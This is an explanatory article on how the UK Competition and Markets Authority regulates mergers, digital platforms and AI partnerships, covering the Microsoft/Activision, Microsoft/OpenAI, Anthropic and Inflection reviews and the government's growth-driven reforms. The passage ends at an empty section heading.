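# Criticism and assessment of the UK CMA's oversight of AI and digital markets

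## What the CMA can do about mergers and large digital firms

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's competition and consumer regulator. A 2013 Act of Parliament established it as a government department independent of ministers, with a duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. It can block mergers, order changes to whole markets and fine firms that mislead their customers. Since January 2025 it has also been able to write binding rules for the largest digital companies, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act).

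Technology companies accused the CMA of overreach when it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard in 2023. Since ministers replaced its chair in January 2025 and pressed it to support economic growth, campaigners, MPs and some academics have complained that it intervenes too little. They object above all to its handling of AI partnerships, in which a large technology firm gives an AI developer money or computing power and receives rights in return, without buying the developer outright. Both complaints concern two procedures, merger control and the regime for firms with "strategic market status", and the CMA's own warnings about AI, published in 2023 and 2024.

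### Merger control

Before the CMA can judge whether a deal harms competition, it must establish that the deal is a "relevant merger situation". According to *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, a deal qualifies only if two businesses come under common ownership or control, the deal is large enough in UK terms, and the CMA acts in time.

A group of employees with their know-how can count as a business for this purpose, even without a company, if they allow an activity to continue under new ownership. In 2024, the CMA took the view that the core team Microsoft hired from the AI start-up Inflection, together with the accompanying licences, met this test.

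"Material influence" is the lowest of three levels of control. An investor has it when it can materially affect the target's commercial policy, including its budget, strategy and senior appointments. This applies even if the investor has never used its influence and has no say in daily management. A holding of more than 25% of the votes is usually enough, because it lets the investor block special resolutions, the shareholder votes that companies need for many major decisions. Below 25%, the CMA looks for additional factors such as board seats, and it has only rarely found material influence below 15%. An investor may also have material influence if it supplies a vital input that the company cannot readily get elsewhere, such as computing power for an AI developer, because it may be able to steer the company by threatening to cut off supply.

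The next level above material influence is "de facto control", the ability to determine a company's policy in practice without a majority of the votes. The highest level is a "controlling interest", generally more than half the votes. Each move up a level can create a new merger situation, so an investor that builds its position in stages may face review more than once. The CMA's decision in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) depended on the distinction between material influence and de facto control, and the CMA acknowledged that no "bright line" separates the two.

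A deal can meet the size requirement in any of three ways:

- The target's UK turnover exceeds a fixed figure. This was £70 million when the CMA opened its reviews of AI partnerships in 2023 and 2024, and it has been £100 million since January 2025.
- The businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK, or a substantial part of it, and the deal adds to that share. At least one of them must now also have UK turnover above £10 million.
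- One business has at least a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and another has some link to the UK. The two need not compete with each other.

The 25% test matters most for young AI companies, whose British sales may be small. The goods or services can be "of any description", so the CMA has considerable freedom in how it defines them, which deal-makers dislike. Even after the CMA clarified its approach in 2025, the law firm Davis Polk called the share of supply and material influence tests "broad and uncertain" compared with those of other jurisdictions. But this breadth also allows the CMA to examine an investment that carries no votes.

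The deadline for acting is a stricter limit. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of most mergers, and it can review a deal that has already closed, but it normally has only four months from completion to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation. If the parties did not disclose the deal, the four months start when it becomes public or when the CMA learns of it, whichever comes first. In the OpenAI case, the CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but it was too late to act on that by the time it opened an investigation in December 2023. When the CMA finds that it has no jurisdiction because there is no relevant merger situation, it does not go on to decide whether the arrangement harms competition, although press reports and company statements can easily make the finding sound like approval.

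If a deal does qualify, CMA staff have 40 working days in Phase 1 to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of a "substantial lessening of competition" (SLC) in a UK market. An SLC is roughly a loss of rivalry serious enough to leave customers with higher prices, poorer quality or less innovation. If staff find such a prospect, the CMA must refer the deal to Phase 2 unless the companies offer changes that resolve the problem or an exception applies, for instance because the market is too small to justify the effort.

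Phase 2 lasts 24 weeks, which the CMA can extend by eight. An Inquiry Group decides the case, rather than the people who decided Phase 1. Its members come from an independent panel that the business secretary appoints. Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime* puts the panel at about 30 people. The standard of proof is also higher than in Phase 1, as the group must think an SLC more likely than not. If it does, it chooses the remedy, which may be a prohibition, a sale of part of the business or conditions on future conduct. Ministers have no say over the competitive assessment. They can intervene only on a few public interest grounds, such as media plurality and the stability of the financial system, and under separate national security law.

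The panel may be abolished. In May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill that would give Phase 2 decisions to committees of the CMA's board, including outside experts, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. Ministers also want to narrow the jurisdiction tests. Their consultation proposed a closed list of factors for material influence and de facto control, including a shareholding threshold of perhaps 15%, according to JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*. Smaller holdings would still count in combination with other factors, which is presumably why Norton Rose Fulbright expected the changes to make little difference in practice.

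### Strategic market status

Merger control applies when control of a business changes, so the CMA cannot use it against a firm that is already dominant and buys nothing. In 2019, a government-commissioned review led by the economist Jason Furman proposed addressing that problem with a dedicated digital markets unit and rules set in advance for platforms with "strategic market status" (SMS), according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The UK's new digital markets regime* (2024). The DMCC Act gave the idea legal force, and the CMA's Digital Markets Unit now runs the regime.

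The CMA must first designate a firm, and each designation covers one digital activity. The CMA opens an investigation, consults, publishes a proposed decision, consults again and decides, normally within nine months. The CMA's *How the UK's digital markets competition regime works* lists three conditions, all of which the firm must meet. It must have UK turnover above £1 billion or global turnover above £25 billion. It must hold "substantial and entrenched" market power in the activity, which the CMA judges by looking five years ahead. It must also have a position of strategic significance, which means that it is very large in the activity, many other businesses depend on it, it can extend its power into other activities, or it has substantial influence over how other firms behave. Google became the first firm to be designated, for general search and search advertising, in October 2025.

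Designation alone requires little of a firm beyond reporting in advance any merger with a UK connection worth £25 million or more. The CMA regulates the firm mainly through conduct requirements, which are binding rules written for that firm. Each must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA can consult on these rules during the designation investigation, but it does not have to impose any. It can also use a pro-competition intervention to tackle the causes of a firm's market power, for example by requiring that rival products work together. The law firm Ashurst notes that the CMA may even order a firm to sell part of its business. A designation lasts five years, and the CMA must open a new investigation at least nine months before it ends.

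If the CMA suspects that a firm has broken a conduct requirement, it investigates, and the firm can then claim the countervailing benefits exemption. The firm has to show that its conduct benefits users, that these benefits outweigh the harm to competition and could not arise without the conduct, and that the conduct is proportionate and does not eliminate effective competition. A firm might claim the exemption for a payment rule that protects users from fraud but hampers rival payment services. If the claim fails, the CMA can order the firm to comply and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover.

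The digital markets regime leaves far more to the regulator's judgement than merger control does. The CMA chooses which firms and activities to investigate, what rules to write and when. Its board and one of the board's committees take the main decisions, without an independent panel. Firms can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but except on fines, the tribunal reviews only whether the decision was lawful. So a board under pressure to be gentler can soften enforcement considerably by not opening investigations. Doing so would break no duty and leave no decision that a rival could easily challenge.

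### Market investigations and consumer law

An older tool, the market investigation, covers any sector of the economy. A panel group examines whether features of a market harm competition, and it can then impose remedies as strong as forced sales and price controls. Weil's *UK government sets out CMA reform agenda* points out that the group need not find that any company has behaved anti-competitively. However, it cannot fine companies for the conduct it has examined. It also cannot confer strategic market status and can only recommend that the CMA's board consider doing so. Together with the preliminary market study, the process can take more than three years.

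The CMA can act faster under consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a business has broken the rules, instead of having to persuade a court, and it can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Cochrane (2026) reported for the CMA, in *Direct consumer enforcement*, that it had opened 20 such investigations by October 2026, including one into Microsoft. It had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines in the preceding six months.

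These rules apply to AI products as they do to any other product. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can act on a user's behalf, in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) said the same day that suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limitations, let them easily control what it can access and how freely it acts, and avoid surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had approached the CMA some weeks before the launch and changed its terms after their talks. The CMA opened no formal case but promised to monitor how the product worked in practice. It did not publish the clauses that Meta changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the talks achieved.

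### The warnings about foundation models

In May 2023 the CMA began a review of foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In its first report, published that September, the CMA welcomed the technology but warned that weak competition could leave a few firms with lasting market power. It proposed seven non-binding principles, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick?* lists as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency.

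The CMA's tone had sharpened by April 2024. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA had been "curious" when it started the work but now had "real concerns", as quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024). The update itself, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), reduced the principles to six. Flexibility was no longer a separate principle, and the choice principle covered the freedom to switch between providers. The access principle called for continuing access to data, computing power and expertise, and the diversity principle for a range of models and business models. Fair dealing ruled out bundling or self-preferencing that shuts out better products. Transparency and accountability mainly concerned consumers.

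The CMA set these principles against three linked risks:

- Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, data and skilled staff, may restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
- Firms already powerful in consumer or business markets may use products such as phones, search engines and office software to steer people towards their own AI services or their partners'.
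- Partnerships among the main players may reinforce or extend the market power that they already hold.

To illustrate the risk from partnerships, the CMA mapped an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments, each involving at least one of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. The count shows how often these firms are involved but little about how much influence each deal gives them, because it weights a distribution agreement and a multibillion-dollar investment equally.

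Critics now hold the CMA to this document, and not always fairly. The CMA did not predict that the partnerships would do harm. It accepted that they might be essential to the success of independent developers, said that each needed judging on its own facts, and cautioned that some would fall outside merger law, perhaps because the parties had designed them that way. But it did make statements specific enough to compare with its later actions. It committed to stepping up its use of merger control to find out which partnerships the law covered. It also named computing power, mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software as activities it might examine under its coming digital powers, though it stressed that it had not chosen among them.

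### Who judges the CMA

Most public assessments of the CMA come from people with something to gain or lose by its decisions.

- Regulated firms and their trade bodies bear the cost of blocked deals and new rules, and want firm limits on discretion. In CCIA's *Refining the UK's competition regime* (2026), the technology industry association warned that moving decisions from the panel to the board could increase confirmation bias.
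- Smaller rivals need fair access to the big platforms, but many also depend on the same companies for investment or hope to sell to them. Many have not followed the debate: a "worrying number" of the founders and investors whom The Entrepreneurs Network's *Compete Overhaul* team contacted had not heard of the 2026 reforms.
- Campaigners and consumer groups judge the CMA by prices, choice and the power of large companies, and their own standing depends on pressing for action. For the consumer group Which?, McDonald, in *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, found the government's case for reform unpersuasive.
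- MPs gave the CMA its powers and have limited means of supervising their use. One complained in the July 2023 debate on TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 11* page that the CMA had come before the responsible select committee only five times in five years.
- Ministers answer for economic growth and want investors to see Britain as open for business. They appoint the CMA's board and panel and issue it a "strategic steer", which, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA finalises changes to its merger control guidance*, called on it to favour interventions that promote growth and investment.
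- Academics seldom have money riding on a case, but some have a design to defend. Furman gave evidence to MPs on the bill that grew out of the 2019 review, and faced a question about the CMA's political accountability from the Conservative MP Jerome Mayhew, as Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2023) shows.
- Competition lawyers know the procedures best and supply much of the published commentary. They also earn their fees largely from the companies under review; Freshfields (2026) based its views on reform expressly on its experience of advising such clients.

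## The Microsoft/Activision dispute, the charge of overreach and the turn to growth

### The Activision case

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of Call of Duty, World of Warcraft and Candy Crush, for $68.7 billion. The CMA began an in-depth review that September and prohibited the purchase on 26 April 2023 because of concerns about cloud gaming, in which players stream games from a remote server and do not need an expensive console or PC. It had also been concerned about consoles, but dropped that concern in March 2023 after its analysis showed that Microsoft would have no financial incentive to make Call of Duty exclusive to Xbox.

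The CMA feared input foreclosure, in which a company buys a supplier and then withholds the supplier's products from competitors. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Activision deal prevented to protect innovation and choice in cloud gaming* (2023), Microsoft already had an estimated 60–70% of cloud gaming worldwide, and it also owned Windows, Xbox and a global network of data centres. An independent Activision would probably start offering its games on cloud services in the foreseeable future. After a merger, Microsoft would make more money by keeping the games for its own service, and rival services would lose titles they needed to attract players.

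Microsoft offered to license Activision's games to other cloud services for ten years. The CMA rejected the offer because it did not properly cover subscription services that bundle many games, or providers that wanted to run the games on operating systems other than Windows, and because it would have set terms that competition would otherwise have determined. The CMA would also have had to police the arrangement worldwide in a fast-changing market.

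Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the decision was "bad for Britain" and that the European Union was a more attractive place to start a business. Downing Street replied that the facts did not support this.

The European Commission approved the deal less than three weeks after the block. Like the CMA, it saw a danger to cloud gaming, but it accepted ten-year licences that let players in Europe stream their Activision games on any cloud service. In July a US court refused the Federal Trade Commission's request to halt the purchase. Within days the CMA had extended its deadline to 29 August, citing "special reasons", according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Activision Blizzard merger inquiry*.

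Despite the extension, the CMA's *Final Decision on possible material change of circumstances or special reasons* (2023) left the prohibition on the original deal in place. Microsoft then submitted a new deal, in which the French publisher Ubisoft would buy the cloud streaming rights outside Europe to Activision's existing games and any it released over the next 15 years. The CMA reviewed this as a fresh merger, relying heavily on the evidence from its April report, and cleared it on 13 October 2023. Sarah Cardell complained that Microsoft could have restructured the deal during the first investigation and had wasted time by insisting on a remedy that would not work. Smith later called the CMA "tough and fair".

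The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom market insights* attributes the clearance to political pressure and the approaching court review of the April decision. The timing makes that hard to rule out. But the sale to Ubisoft removed the rights from Microsoft's control, which a promise to license them would not have done, so the CMA ended up with a stronger remedy than the Commission had accepted.

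### The overreach charge

Critics reasonably called the CMA's argument speculative, since every step in it was a forecast. The CMA cited a projection that the British cloud gaming market might be worth £1 billion by 2026, although Google had closed its own service, Stadia, three months before the decision. But merger control relies largely on forecasts, because it is usually too late to act once the harm appears. The CMA also dropped its theory about consoles when the data didn't support it, which counts in its favour. Events since the takeover cannot settle the dispute, because Microsoft never acquired most of the rights that the CMA expected it to withhold. Weak growth in cloud gaming would show that the market forecast was wrong, but not whether Microsoft would have shut out its rivals.

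Companies also complained that the CMA was out of step with other regulators. In the Activision case, the CMA and the European Commission both saw a problem in cloud gaming but differed over the remedy. The overall merger figures seem to give the complaint more support. Between 2020 and 2024, 16% of the CMA's merger investigations ended with the deal blocked or abandoned, compared with 2% for the Commission, according to Frontier Economics' *Tough on mergers, or just misunderstood?*.

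Those percentages compare different things, however. Companies must notify the Commission of every deal above certain turnover thresholds, so its total includes many harmless ones. Notification is voluntary in Britain, where the CMA picks out the deals that concern it. According to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes*, the CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025 and formally investigated 39. Only 0.1% of the 881 were blocked or abandoned. The choice of denominator can change the verdict. The CMA put the figure for 2024 at 0.2%, while the law firm Steptoe, in *UK Competition and Markets Authority merger outcome statistics*, called the same year the most interventionist on record. The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) adds that "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small competitor to shut it down, usually fall below the EU's turnover thresholds but can be reviewed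 under the CMA's share of supply test.

The CMA became much tougher on mergers after 2018. Figures on the Law Society's website show eight prohibitions in the 13 years to March 2018 and 11 in the next six. The Global Legal Post counts 30 interventions between 2018 and 2022 in mergers with no British-based party, compared with three or fewer a year previously. Brexit explains some of this, because the CMA took over the UK side of large deals that the European Commission had previously reviewed alone. But the CMA did not gain those cases until January 2021, and ten deals had already been blocked, abandoned or unwound in 2019.

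| Year of decision | Phase 2 outcomes | Cleared | Cleared with remedies | Prohibited | Abandoned or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019/20 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020/21 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2021/22 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022/23 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023/24 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024/25 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025/26 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The complaint that the CMA's procedure is slow and confusing has the most support, including from the CMA's own leadership. The Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 24 February 2026, records Gurr, who became interim chair in 2025, telling MPs that businesses had found the CMA too slow and were "not quite sure what the process is". He thought that the two-phase system, with its change of decision-makers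 halfway through, particularly puzzled foreign companies. Activision is a weaker example of delay than it seems, because the CMA's in-depth review took about seven of the 21 months from signing to clearance, and its review of the Ubisoft version took under two.

Of all the accusations against the CMA, the claim that it deterred investment matters most to ministers and has the least evidence behind it. Microsoft announced £2.5 billion of British investment within weeks of the clearance and $30 billion more in September 2025, though nobody outside the company knows what it would have spent otherwise. Gurr believed that British business investment had been the lowest in the G7 for each of the past 15 years, which would mean the weakness began well before the CMA's tougher period. When Yuan Yang, a Labour MP, asked whether the CMA had contributed to it, Gurr would not say.

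Gurr argued that uncertainty about the rules tends to make companies delay investments, which may take 10 to 30 years to pay off. This is plausible, but it was based on conversations with businesses, and Gurr put no figure on the effect. Intervention can also attract investment. Gurr partly credited open banking, a CMA initiative that gave new firms access to data held by the big banks, for the success of Britain's financial technology sector. The Conservative MP Alison Griffiths, who once worked for the sector's trade body, doubted that open banking was the main cause.

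### The growth pivot

The government acted without waiting for better evidence. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told an investment summit in London that regulators, especially competition regulators, needed to take growth as seriously as the investors there did. Three months later ministers removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, saying they wanted a different strategic approach. They replaced him with Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, who continued to run the Natural History Museum. When he left, Bokkerink warned against a CMA "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests".

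Ministers then set out their priorities for the CMA in a strategic steer, which it must take into account. The final version, of 15 May 2025, made economic growth an overriding national priority and asked the CMA to support business confidence, according to JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA's Competition Regime*.

Cardell, who stayed on as chief executive, responded with the "4Ps" of pace, predictability, proportionality and process. For mergers, the CMA cut its target for the discussions before a formal review from 65 working days to 40, and for clearing simple cases from 35 to 25. It also became more willing to accept promises about future conduct, which it had refused from Microsoft, although Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the CMA still prefers companies to sell assets. This shift had begun before Bokkerink left. In December 2024 the CMA let the mobile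 networks Vodafone and Three merge in return for commitments on network investment and prices.

At the February 2026 hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrongly said that the CMA had "vetoed zero mergers" over the past year. In September 2025 the CMA had prohibited Spreadex's purchase of Sporting Index, a rival in spread betting, and in January 2026 it had blocked the caterer Aramark's purchase of its competitor Entier. Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* counts both as prohibitions, but points out that Spreadex was an old case, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal had sent back to the CMA for a new decision. Gurr also overlooked Spreadex when he told MPs that the CMA had blocked nothing in 2025. The CMA's annual statistics list one blocked deal for that year. Gurr's breakdown of four Phase 2 cases matches the official one, so the blocked deal is probably Aramark/Entier, counted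 under the year in which the CMA investigated it.

Byrne was wrong about the number but had noticed a real fall in interventions. Gurr answered, fairly, that one block more or less in a year means little, but a broader count is harder to dismiss. Compass Lexecon (2026) found eight significant interventions in 2025: six clearances with remedies and two unconditional clearances after a full Phase 2 review. It considered each of them broadly reasonable, but the total was the lowest in 20 years, and a lack of mergers did not explain the fall. That finding is hard to reconcile with Gurr's statement to Yang that the CMA's merger work was "very much demand driven". However, economics consultancies such as Compass Lexecon earn fees from merger investigations, so they have a financial interest in seeing more of them.

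### The charge of lost independence

In a February 2025 letter, a coalition of critics accused ministers of undermining the CMA's independence. The campaign group Foxglove has since claimed that the turn to growth decided the outcome of the OpenAI case. MPs raised the issue of independence when the government proposed to make Gurr's appointment permanent. Byrne asked how Gurr would handle an investment that increased spending in Britain but made a market more concentrated.

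Gurr, who trained as a mathematician, called this a "constrained optimisation problem". In his view, the CMA should encourage as much business investment as possible but must never reduce competition or harm consumers. Taken literally, this fully answers Byrne, because no amount of investment could justify clearing a merger that fails the legal test.

The formula is less reassuring in practice. As the Activision case showed, the CMA has to predict whether a merger will reduce competition, and a regulator that hopes for investment may come to predict less harm without relaxing the constraint. The formula also covers only harm that the CMA has decided to look for, and the CMA has wide discretion over which deals to call in. Yang pointed out that a rule against making competition worse also treats the present level of competition as good enough. Gurr denied thinking so and said that the CMA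 needed to do more for consumers.

Later in the hearing Gurr gave a rather different account, in which the strategic steer tells the CMA how to weight growth against consumer protection and independent experts decide individual cases within that framework. Under such a weighting, a large enough gain in growth could outweigh some harm to consumers, which an absolute constraint would not allow. Gurr said that ministers had not interfered in any individual decision during the previous 12 months, and nobody at the hearing gave a counterexample. The dispute is mostly about the framework, which the government influences openly and lawfully.

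MPs were also uneasy about Gurr's links to Amazon. Byrne asked whether Gurr would withdraw from any decision on giving the company strategic market status. Gurr had left Amazon in 2020, had sold all Amazon shares on becoming interim chair, and did not sit on the committees that decide such cases. But Gurr promised only to consider the matter "case by case", adding that all the advice so far had been that there was no reason to withdraw. Byrne said the perception would be a problem. Gurr eventually conceded that it would be "challenging" to sit on one of those committees in a case about Amazon, but did not promise to withdraw. The concession also did not cover the main board, which Gurr chairs and whose guidance the committees must take into account.

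The committee published its report, *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate* (2026), two days after the hearing. The business secretary wrote to the committee about the report on 24 March (*Letter from the Secretary of State*, 2026).

### The plan to abolish the panel

The most lasting change may be the government's plan to replace the independent panel, which blocked the Activision deal, with committees of the CMA's board. *Refining our competition regime*, the Department for Business and Trade's January 2026 consultation on the plan, called independent regulation "the bedrock of the UK's approach" and, in the next paragraph, praised the CMA for having "emphatically answered this government's call" to do more for growth.

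Gurr defended the plan as a way to repair accountability. MPs question the chair and ministers issue the steer, but the law bars the chair from any involvement in the panel's decisions. As a result, he said, there was "literally no line" from Parliament to the people who decide. The same experts could still sit on cases, but they would have to work within the board's framework, as they already do in the digital markets regime. The CMA's response to the *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* supported the vast majority of the reforms. Griffiths suggested that CMA staff had written part of the government's consultation document, which Gurr denied.

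Many lawyers who act for merging companies dislike the idea, although their clients had complained loudest about the panel's most famous decision. Freshfields' *UK government heralds major changes to UK merger control regime* warns that Phase 2 would lose the panel's "fresh pair of eyes", one of the last significant limits on the power of the CMA's executives in merger cases. Norton Rose Fulbright reports a concern that political considerations might influence, or appear to influence, a committee of board members. It also asks whether they would have enough time for the detail. Both objections could hold, since a company could face a committee too ready to agree with CMA staff, and a consumer group could face one too anxious to please ministers. Much would depend on how many outsiders sat on each committee. Linklaters' *Thirty-first Platypus Post* says that the government wants to draw them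 from a new pool of experts, and calls the proposals far-reaching although they are presented as fine-tuning.

The reform has survived a change of prime minister. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026, and Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership* still lists the panel's abolition among the planned changes. Menon (2026) reported in September, in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*, that Burnham had kept the pro-growth steer and brought back Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary who had removed Bokkerink. But the panel will continue to decide Phase 2 cases until the Competition Reform Bill becomes law.

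## The AI partnership reviews and the charge of unchecked concentration

In 2024 and 2025 the CMA examined five deals between large technology companies and AI developers and intervened in none. In four cases it decided that merger law gave it no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether the deal harmed competition. It reached that question only over Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, where it found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition (SLC). The CMA's published decisions give these grounds:

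| Deal | Date of decision | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Relevant merger situation, but no realistic prospect of an SLC | Cleared |
| Amazon/Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Turnover and share of supply tests not met; material influence left undecided | No jurisdiction |
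| Alphabet/Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence; turnover test not met; share of supply left undecided | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No move from material influence to de facto control | No jurisdiction |

Press reports often missed the difference. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) treated a lack of jurisdiction as approval, and PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI* presented a finding about the deal's size as one about its effects. The CMA was more careful. It used the word "cleared" on its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) page, but wrote on its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) page only that the partnership "does not qualify for investigation".

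### Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds from the French developer Mistral. The bonds would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares and came with no board seat or veto. Microsoft would supply only a modest part of Mistral's computing power, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and Snowflake.

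The CMA used this easy case to explain when a developer's dependence on a supplier might amount to material influence. It applied the idea to deals for distributing models as well as for computing power, and said possible signs included exclusivity and limits on how the developer sold its technology. Weil, which advised Microsoft in the OpenAI case, saw the AI reviews as a chance for the CMA to consider that question. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the CMA's explanation as so vague that it cast suspicion over almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer.

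Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was a more serious candidate. Amazon had invested $4 billion, was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and could advise its management on significant business issues. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that such arrangements could contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they had because the deal failed the size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no category of goods or services in which the two companies together supplied 25% of the UK market. CCIA (2024) had told the CMA to expect this, since the CMA itself had counted more than 300 competitors in foundation models.

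The CMA did rule on Google's influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no seat on Anthropic's board. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, but mostly about technical matters, and Anthropic had avoided relying on a single supplier. The CMA added that other investors, including Amazon, had considerable expertise and status of their own. These findings are a fair reason to doubt that Google could steer Anthropic, but they do not settle whether Amazon could, a question the CMA had left unresolved two months earlier.

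The Inflection case shows how broadly the CMA could interpret its jurisdiction when it chose to. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's employees, including two of its founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business, because Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and remained free to develop it. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA replied that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so the team and its know-how were enough to count as a business.

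Inflection's sales were too small to meet the turnover test, so the CMA measured shares of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5%, which together fell well short of the 25% threshold. But the CMA also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which raised the combined share to between 60% and 70%.

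The evidence on competition favoured Microsoft. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the web data, and its traffic barely grew in early 2024 while many rivals' traffic rose. Competitors told the CMA that Pi's speciality, emotionally sensitive conversation, put little pressure on them, and the CMA thought they could copy Pi's features if users came to value them. The CMA acknowledged that the web data left out visits through apps, but company documents supported the same conclusion.

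### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and has accepted that it has had material influence over the company since then. The CMA chose not to investigate at the time because the industry was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. It probably had little choice, since a company without UK customers has no UK turnover and no share of supply to add to Microsoft's.

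The four-month limit for acting on the 2019 deal had passed years before ChatGPT made OpenAI commercially important in late 2022. This gap in the law let an investor acquire influence over a developer that was too small for the size tests, and keep that influence once the developer had grown, without the CMA ever having a realistic chance to review the deal. After that, the CMA could get a new case only if the investor's influence rose to de facto control.

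The CMA's decision not to investigate in February 2023 is easier to criticise. Microsoft had just committed another $10 billion, and it sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February. The CMA believed that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements did not change this. The formal terms gave some support to this view, as they dropped an unused right to appoint a director to the non-profit that controls OpenAI. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, and had an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. An investigation then would have examined the relationship when OpenAI had fewer alternatives, although it might still have found no de facto control.

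The CMA changed its mind because of events at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft announced that it had hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and four days after the dismissal the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Heise's *Microsoft & OpenAI* called Microsoft's ability to decide who ran its partner a clear sign of de facto control. On 8 December, the CMA began to look into whether Microsoft had gained such control.

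Internal documents showed that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and very little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but gave OpenAI's executives and staff an important share of the credit. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

The case for control rested more on the companies' everyday relationship. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it changed its position, identified five critical inputs over which Microsoft had some influence, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that influence. The CMA also found that OpenAI had proposed a collaboration in 2023 with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and that the collaboration did not go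 ahead after OpenAI raised it with Microsoft. The CMA removed most of the other examples from the published decision as commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close Microsoft came to control.

Meanwhile OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right to send an observer to OpenAI's board meetings in July 2024. In October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would have a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity instead of being its exclusive supplier. It also allowed OpenAI to build capacity with others, which made the Stargate data centre project in the United States possible. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host the service through which other businesses build OpenAI's models into their products.

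Six weeks later the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. It relied particularly on the recent changes, and its conclusion covered the partnership "in its current form". It did not separately decide whether Microsoft had held de facto control at some earlier point, such as the end of 2023. It also did not decide whether the partnership met the size tests or reduced competition, and it wrote that its lack of jurisdiction was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise". Its initial concerns were that Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's models for rival cloud providers and software companies, and that the two companies competed with each other in models and chatbots.

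### The campaigners' complaint

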